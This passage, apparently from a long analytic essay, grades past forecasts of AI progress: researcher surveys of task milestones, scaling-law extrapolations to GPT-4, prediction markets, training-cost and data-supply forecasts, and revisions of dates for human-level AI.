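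Levermore was more encouraged by a test in which he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got a score of 0.31. That was a single random shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Respondents did have some idea of the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, but they gave only about a 10% chance to six of the ten tasks that AI went on to do. Those misses cancelled out most of the benefit to their score.

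In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the same median answers with the years he thought AI had done each task. Six tasks came sooner than the median and six later. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by 2022, but it had not.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. By Alexander's dates, transcription, Python programming and answering open-ended questions came early, while folding laundry, phone banking and beating the best StarCraft players were late. As with the Metaculus questions that Prieto checked, the early and late errors cancelled when the tasks were pooled, so the good overall result would have misled someone who wanted to know about language models in particular.

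### How much depends on the grader?

Levermore counted the school essay as not yet done, but Alexander dated it to 2023. Counting it as done raises Levermore's Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24, slightly worse than giving every task the same chance.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Levermore and Alexander did not count Atari as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57. Zhang and colleagues found that AI had publicly achieved two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, by the start of 2022. The 2016 respondents had expected about four, but the difference was within the range of uncertainty.

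Some task descriptions make these disputes likely. The Python task, for example, requires code for an algorithm such as quicksort from a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A language model was probably trained on many quicksort programs, so a grader has to decide whether "given" covers the training data or just the prompt.

The definition of feasible causes a different problem, because a task that no system has done may still have been feasible if nobody tried it. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility for Angry Birds, where academic groups with modest computing resources have won most of the annual competitions. The competition's organizers suspect instead that current methods are unsuited to the game. Graders who count only public achievements will tend to underestimate the pace of progress.

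### Why did the 2022 answers look so much worse?

In the summer of 2022, respondents answered the same questions, worded almost identically. Alexander found that nine tasks were achieved earlier than the median forecast, and none on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early.

AI had done three of these tasks before the survey opened. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, including a World Series champion, yet respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents also expected that in 2025 AI would be able to sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python code, but Alexander judged that AI had done both in 2021. The organizers had kept every old question so that they could compare the surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already done the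 task.

Respondents might have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. Alexander tested this explanation against five tasks that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT was the first to do. It appeared less than four months after the survey closed, so nobody could have recognized these as old achievements. The median waits for them were still between four and ten years:

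| Task | Year expected in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sort much longer lists of numbers than those in training | 2027 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2027 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2031 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2032 |

These answers are less accurate than they look once the survey's definition is applied. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so at least one laboratory was already less than a year from doing all five tasks. The correct answer was therefore zero years, although respondents outside OpenAI had no easy way to know this.

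Still, the count of nine early and none late exaggerates the failure. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so any task AI had already done had to count as early and none could yet be late. The eight extreme misses are better evidence. If the 32 forecasts were well calibrated, AI should achieve about three of the tasks before the dates by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of doing so. Excluding the three old achievements leaves at least five such misses among 29 tasks. That is still too many, but most of them reflect a single surprise, ChatGPT.

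Alexander's grading also varied between the surveys. His table for 2016 lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done, and his table for 2022 lists both as not done. Counting both as done would raise the number of early tasks from nine to 11.

### Did respondents just name a comfortable distance?

Alexander suspected that people give whatever wait sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. He compared this to Platt's Law, a joke named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If six years is the natural way to say that a problem is hard but solvable, people asked in 2016 will say 2022, and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the solution then arrives in 2023, the first group will look like much better forecasters, even though both groups reasoned in the same way.

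Alexander found that the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys, which were six years apart. The dates would not have moved if respondents had fixed dates in mind, and would have moved by six years if they always expected the tasks to be the same number of years away. He concluded that the truth was about halfway between the two.

That median combines tasks that behaved very differently. Grouping his figures by the wait that respondents gave in 2016 produces this pattern:

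| Median wait in 2016 | Number of tasks | Median change in expected date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| More than 10 years | 4 | 19 years earlier |

For tasks that had seemed close, respondents moved the expected date later by almost as much time as had passed, as Alexander's explanation predicts. They mostly kept the same date for tasks that had seemed ten years away. They expected the four most distant tasks, which included writing a bestseller and proving publishable theorems, much sooner than before.

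Respondents also favored round numbers. In 2016 the median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. The usual answer got shorter, but it rarely fell much below five years for tasks respondents believed were unsolved. This habit would cause little error when the true wait was five or ten years, but a large error when it was a few months. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because a task that gets an unusually short estimate in one survey will tend to get a longer one in the next.

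Unclear wording also contributed to the poor answers. In 2016, people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to group unfamiliar images said 2020, while people asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%. This inconsistency suggests that many respondents had no settled view. But the wording was the same in 2022, so it can't explain why the later answers were worse.

The same objection applies to respondents' specialties. The organizers assigned tasks at random, and a researcher who works on robot arms may know little about language models. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when machines would outperform people at every task. This limited expertise may well explain why respondents were poor at ranking the tasks: Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order. But the 2016 respondents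 came from the same two conferences and had the same mixture of specialties.

The 2019 survey is a more direct test because Zhang and colleagues asked some of the same people again. If people always predict that a task is the same number of years away, the predicted dates should have moved about three years later between 2016 and 2019. Among newly recruited respondents, however, 13 of 18 task dates moved earlier. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey asked when AI would publicly achieve a task, which is a higher bar than when the task would be feasible.

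Respondents who took part in both surveys did not become more optimistic. Those asked how many years away the tasks were gave longer estimates in 2019 than in 2016, though this may only reflect the higher bar set in 2019. The comparison covers 41 people, with fewer than ten pairs of forecasts for any one task, so it is inconclusive.

Alexander's explanation therefore works best for tasks that respondents thought were a few years away, where the 2022 survey's forecasts were least accurate. It doesn't explain their forecasts for harder tasks. The 2016 survey also benefited from luck, because respondents' forecasts for several language tasks happened to fall close to when language models became able to do them.

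### How did the dates move after ChatGPT?

By October 2023, respondents had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, they gave earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 and later dates for 11. The average date moved one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average predicted wait had shortened by over two years. If respondents had predicted the same wait as before, the average date would have moved more than a year later.

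Expectations shifted unevenly over a year of conspicuous progress in language models. Among respondents asked to estimate a number of years, the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel or story fell by about six years, and the wait for it to give good answers to unsettled questions fell by about five. The wait for it to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals changed by less than a tenth of a year, so the expected date moved about a year later.

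Grace and colleagues compared respondents' forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. The expected dates were later for 15 tasks and earlier for three, even though researchers had become more optimistic about these tasks since 2022.

### The mathematics forecasts and 2026

The 2023 survey included seven new tasks, one of which was to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, list the tasks that respondents expected to take longer than ten years:

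| Task | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 years |

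Of the survey's 39 tasks, researchers expected AI to take longest to solve an open math problem, with a 50% chance by about 2050. The survey's examples were the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

AI reached this level about three years after the survey. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the following month.

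The forecast was therefore about 24 years too late, but it did not rule out an early result. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of 27 years would imply about a 7% chance of success in the first three. This is only a rough guide to how surprised respondents should have been, because their probability curves had other shapes. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible up to a year before a laboratory completes it.

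The survey also required the system to choose a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians had guided at each stage would not qualify. But even if none of the 2026 proofs met that condition exactly, it would be hard to defend a forecast that such a proof would probably take another 24 years.

Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems by about 2045, but this forecast is harder to grade. The task requires a system to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of them as well. Solving a famous problem shows that a system can produce a publishable proof, but other people posed the problem, and a handful of such results doesn't show that the system can do this routinely. Respondents expected AI to achieve this task five years before solving the open problem, presumably because most published theorems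 are easier to prove than the Riemann hypothesis. A grader who takes the wording literally could conclude that AI did the two tasks in the opposite order.

Researchers' median for this forecast had already fallen from 50 years in 2016 to 15 years in 2022, which put the date at 2037. The 22-year figure from 2023 comes from the combined curves, which include those of respondents who were asked for probabilities and tended to give later dates, so it is not a reversal of that drop.

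The surveys' forecasts were wrong for both the task expected soonest and the task expected last. In 2022 respondents expected AI to beat Angry Birds before achieving any other task, but Alexander still counted the game as unbeaten a year later. The order they predicted resembles a ranking of how hard the tasks are for people, which was a poor guide to what AI would do first.

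## Could the next model be predicted from trends in scale?

The surveyed researchers relied mostly on judgment, but other forecasters extrapolated from earlier models. As developers trained larger models on more text, the models' average prediction error had fallen along a smooth curve, which forecasters could extend to the next model. Extending the curve predicted the average error well, but it was less reliable for scores on particular tests. Forecasters also had to guess how much computing power developers would use to train the next model, and several guessed far too low.

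### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers call this error the loss. To measure it, they give the model some text and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30.

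Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data.

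DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this work, and trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its size penalty is therefore about 0.083 and its data penalty about 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. At that loss, the model assigns the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 14%.

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. An influential scaling law from 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They predicted that DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher would have been better at a quarter of the size with four times the text. They trained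 such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute, and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

This forecast from small models to a larger one succeeded, but it also exposed an error in the earlier law. The 2020 study had mostly used much smaller models and had trained them all on the same schedule, which made extra text look less useful than it was. Developers had followed its advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

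Extrapolating a long way is still risky. For a trillion-parameter model, two of Hoffmann and colleagues' three fitting methods gave ideal amounts of text of 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on models outside the set used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and tested models widened.

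### From average error to test scores

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. They want to know whether the model can pass an exam or write a program, and the formula doesn't answer that. Applying it to three models from before GPT-4 shows the difficulty:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.002 | 43.9% |
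| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 67.5% |

Between GPT-3 and Gopher, the calculated loss falls by 0.009 and the MMLU score rises by 16 points. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the loss falls more than six times as much, but the score rises by only 7.5 points. GPT-3's calculated loss is approximate, because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text and training methods. But outside forecasters had to use such estimates, since they could not measure an unreleased model's loss.

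### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI was in a much better position to make predictions, because it could train small models in the same way as the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

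The second forecast was about HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. If a small model's typical pass rate is 13.5%, the left-hand side is 2. If k is 0.1, a thousand times as much compute would halve that to 1, a pass rate of about 37%.

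OpenAI fitted this relationship to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one the report shows in detail, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

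These results are impressive for such a large extrapolation, but they cover the problems best suited to OpenAI's method. The method needs a measurable pass rate, so it applies only to problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. It can't predict when a larger model will solve a problem that none of the smaller ones could. OpenAI also recorded these forecasts privately and published them along with the results, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had made other forecasts that failed.

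The GPT-4 Technical Report also includes a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds at the time, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did better, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### An outsider's forecast

Stephen McAleese used public information to forecast GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before its release. He later graded his predictions in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*.

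He first assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months. This gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute. Because Hoffmann and colleagues had found that models like GPT-3 had too little training text, he assumed that OpenAI would keep GPT-4 at 175 billion parameters and train it on 4 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave a loss of 1.87 for such a model. Finally, he drew a straight line through the calculated losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models and used it to predict GPT-4's score.

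| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations | About 2.2 × 10²⁵, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Type of input | Text only | Text and images |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 or 32,768 tokens, depending on the version |
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |

The error in McAleese's compute estimate is enough to explain the MMLU miss. With Epoch AI's estimate of compute and the same ratio of text to parameters, GPT-4 would have about 400 billion parameters and be trained on about 9.2 trillion tokens. The formula then gives a loss of 1.83, and a straight line through the same five models gives an MMLU score of about 87%. McAleese, however, thought the biggest weakness of his method was that it left out new techniques, such as image input.

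That near-perfect agreement is partly luck. The line misses GPT-3's score by almost nine points. It also cannot hold for much better models, because it reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77, while the formula allows losses as low as 1.69. Still, McAleese's method of predicting scores from compute worked better than his guess about compute.

McAleese and a commenter judged the same seven-point MMLU error differently, using two valid calculations. McAleese divided the error by GPT-4's actual score of 86.4% and got about 8%, which he considered fairly accurate. The commenter compared wrong answers instead. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% too many errors.

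The difference matters most near the top of a scale. Forecasting 91% when the result is 99% is an error of 8% by the first method, but it predicts nine times as many mistakes as the model made. The number of mistakes is more important to someone who has to check the model's work. The MMLU record before GPT-4 was 75.2%, so the no-change baseline was 11.2 points too low. McAleese's error was a little under two-thirds as large. Metaculus' forecast of about 83%, made seven months earlier, was closer.

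### What did prediction markets add?

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders bet on when OpenAI would release GPT-4 and what it would be able to do. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by a Manifold employee, reports that traders reacted mainly to news and rumors. In late 2022 they were optimistic about an early release, but they became less so in the new year. The price jumped on 9 March, when an executive at Microsoft Germany said that the release was imminent. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later.

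The employee met traders who said they were betting on inside information. One had allegedly lost everything because OpenAI delayed a planned launch. Even real knowledge of a company's plans did not reliably predict when it would launch a model.

Traders were also unsure about a model that the public could already use. The chatbot that Microsoft had launched in its Bing search engine in February was running on GPT-4, but the market's probability of this stayed between 50% and 60%.

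The market's most conspicuous failure was on a puzzle called Monty Fall. In the better-known Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In Monty Fall, the host slips and opens an empty door by accident, so switching and staying are equally likely to win.

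Manifold's traders became steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve the Monty Fall puzzle, partly because Bing's chatbot, which used the same underlying model, had solved it in "precise" mode. But GPT-4 failed, and commenters reported that it was right in 0 of 7 trials and 0 of 10. Another commenter got the correct answer every time by asking the model whether it was sure. The traders' prediction was wrong because success depended on how people prompted the model.

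### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Puzzles like this are hard to forecast partly because tests on small models may show no sign of an ability that larger models have. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models perform no better than chance and performance rises sharply beyond some scale. Their examples, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

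Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps might come from the scoring method. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, a model gets each digit right independently, and the grader accepts only a completely correct answer. The probability of a correct answer is then the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
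| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in real models, where all-or-nothing scores jump while the loss and the probability of each token change smoothly.

Forecasters should therefore extrapolate the smooth quantity, here accuracy per digit, and then convert it into a score. OpenAI did something similar when it used the logarithm of the pass rate. The jump in the score is still real for a user, who needs all ten digits of the sum to be correct. The conversion also has to be right, and a small error in the predicted accuracy per digit becomes a large error in the score.

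Some sudden improvements persist under a different measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). A forecaster could not locate that threshold just by predicting the loss accurately.

The word "emergent" has also caused confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for any ability that developers did not explicitly train a model to have, such as legal reasoning. Schaeffer's argument doesn't apply to this meaning, because an ability can improve smoothly and still surprise people if nobody thought to test for it.

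Human intuition about difficulty doesn't help much in predicting the order in which abilities appear. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay from before GPT-4's release, noted that GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to translate well between many pairs of languages. The surveyed researchers had the same problem when they ranked tasks.

### How reliable is extrapolation in general?

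Later research tested these methods on many more tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Small changes in method could also change the trend. As loss fell, one research group's models improved smoothly on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while another group's scores rose and fell. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training dataset looked better.

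The 61% failure rate may not apply to forecasts about leading models. One of the two groups had trained only models of up to a billion parameters, and a small model may score no better than chance on a test that large models do well on. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far in training and its losses on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But this method needs results from partway through a model's training, which nobody outside OpenAI had for GPT-4.

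Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested methods that outsiders could use. They repeatedly fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods went straight from training compute or release date to a benchmark score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either people's ratings in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, or a combined score on other benchmarks. The typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points, were:

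| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method therefore started from a model's release date rather than its compute. The date is a proxy for better training methods as well as larger budgets, while compute reflects only the budgets. The ranking of methods is uncertain because few of the 38 models were leaders when they came out. Even the lowest typical error, about eight points, is slightly larger than McAleese's on MMLU.

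Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best scores in January 2026 would be 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Compared with the best scores at the end of 2025, the first forecast was about six points too high and the second 16 points too low. Epoch AI compared forecasters' survey answers with the same scores, and those answers had nearly the same errors, so extrapolation and human judgment performed about equally well on these two benchmarks.

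### How much would training cost?

A forecast based on scale depends on an accurate estimate of how large the next model will be. XPT participants predicted how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run had already reached $60 million in 2023.

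Both groups' forecasts for 2030 were further out, at roughly $100 million to $180 million for the most expensive training run, as Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, had published a model in 2020 that assumed a billion-dollar run in 2025. She considered this somewhat less likely in 2022, but in 2023 she still thought the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

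Companies rarely publish their actual training costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. This assumes 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time at a rental price of about $2 an hour. Epoch AI based the number of hours on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and put the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

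Grok 4 therefore cost about three to five times as much as XPT participants expected for 2030, and it came out five years earlier. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was better, at about twice the Grok 4 estimate. The evidence doesn't settle whether anyone reached $1 billion by then, because the most expensive run may have been an unreleased one. Cotra expected this to be the case at any time, with the unreleased run costing two to eight times as much as the most expensive released model.

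The two forecasts differed mainly in method. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that many XPT forecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra asked how much companies would pay if they thought they could build a transformative system. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million to about $300 million. Spending on Grok 4 exceeded their 2050 forecast within three years of the tournament.

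Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. According to a comment on the Planned Obsolescence article, which cited the tournament's report, the experts had started with much higher figures for 2030 and lowered them after talking to other participants. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

Extending the trend in spending would have helped, but the forecast depended heavily on which estimate of the trend was used. Epoch AI later calculated that the cost of training leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Starting from $60 million in 2023, this gives about $350 million in 2025. An earlier analysis had found a doubling time of about six months, which gives $960 million. Grok 4's estimated cost falls between these two figures. An influential 2018 OpenAI analysis had found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have given over $6 billion.

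Although XPT superforecasters were pessimistic about some inputs, they expected the compute needed to reach a given result in image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, whereas Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5 years for AI more broadly. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate, based on past data, of 0.75 years. If that rate continued, both had underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed.

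The cost of one training run also leaves out most of what a company spends. Denain and Wu explain that developers first pay for experiments, synthetic training data and models that they never release. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who expected AI companies to spend at least a billion dollars on compute was right by 2024, even if no single run cost that much.

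### Would developers run out of text?

After the Chinchilla results, data mattered as much as money. If a trillion-parameter model needed at least 26.5 trillion tokens, developers might not find enough good text. One estimate at the time put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, at about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust this stock before 2026.

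Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024. They estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. They changed their estimate because of findings that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as text from more selective sources, and that models could learn from the same text several times. In the original forecast, they had treated the supply of good text as nearly fixed, although developers had a strong incentive to find ways to use more of it.

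Growth in the compute used for initial training, in which models learn from large amounts of text, paused in 2025, though not mainly because of a lack of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that trend for GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI had also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning improved its models with much less compute, so it gave GPT-5 less initial training than GPT-4.5, a larger model that had disappointed many people when it was released a few months earlier. A forecaster who extended the trend would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by more than a factor of ten and missed the change in training that made the model better.

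## How did forecasters revise their dates for human-level AI?

Forecasters have revised their dates for when AI will match people at every kind of work several times, and the revisions give some idea of how well they handled new evidence. Nobody can grade the forecasts themselves until AI reaches that level or the predicted date passes.

### What should a revision look like?

Forecasters who have used all their evidence can't predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, but expects next year's models to raise that to 40%, should say 40% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a 25% chance of news that raises the forecast to 60% balances a 75% chance of news that lowers it to 20%:

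0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

A large revision is therefore reasonable if the news behind it was surprising. But over the life of a forecast, the squared changes should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For 30% this is 0.21. A jump from 30% to 60% contributes 0.09, so a forecaster who makes that jump, reverses it and makes it again has reached 0.27, which is already above the average.

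These rules apply exactly to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but only roughly to a median date. Each year without human-level AI rules out the earliest dates in the forecast, so the median moves later even if nothing surprising happens.

### The researchers' dates

In all three of their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked about two versions of human-level AI, both defined by what is feasible rather than what has been adopted. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

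| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of automating all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of automating all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The passage of time alone should have moved the 2016 median for HLMI about three years later by 2022. Instead, it moved one year earlier, a small revision for a period that included GPT-3. The occupation date moved 26 years later. News about AI could hardly justify moving the two dates in opposite directions, and only 97 people had answered the occupation question in 2016, so the 26-year shift may well be noise.

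In 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. Grace and colleagues found that the change in the full automation date was statistically significant among respondents who had estimated a number of years (p = 0.005).

### How much of this is wording?

The 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the gaps in the earlier surveys were even larger. The two questions ought to have similar answers, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

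Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they were asked about "occupations", or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions. The jobs they named as among the last are weak evidence against the physical-work explanation, because the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science.

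Alexander compares the gap to one in a 2010 poll, where more people supported military service when the question said "gays" than when it said "homosexuals". He thinks that in both cases, people without a settled view formed one while reading the question.

Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a number of years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

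This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision. But the surveys used both methods each time, so the gap casts more doubt on the level of the forecast than on the change. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 37-year answer from the 2022 survey. The venues added in 2023 don't seem to explain the revision either, since researchers who published there held similar opinions to the other respondents.

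The revised forecasts were inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but they didn't give AI the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics until 2050. Human mathematicians solve such problems, so machines that do every task better than people must be able to solve them too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers put the mathematics date even later, at about 2054. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was produced with AI less than two years after that survey.

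### The Metaculus dates

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast an easier milestone. A single system has to pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass as human in conversation, and explain its choices to the judges. A companion question on general AI has harder tests, including answering expert-level questions on any subject and assembling a Lego set.

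The forecast for weakly general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3, according to Alexander. Forecasters then added back about 15 years for no reason he could find. The date dropped again around April 2022, when Google published PaLM. In May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect on the date.

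Some users explained their revisions in the comments. One wrote that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore", because Google could improve its models just by adding chips. Tenobrus said that PaLM had confirmed the scaling laws, and that even predictable results "still remove uncertainty". TemetNosce thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand".

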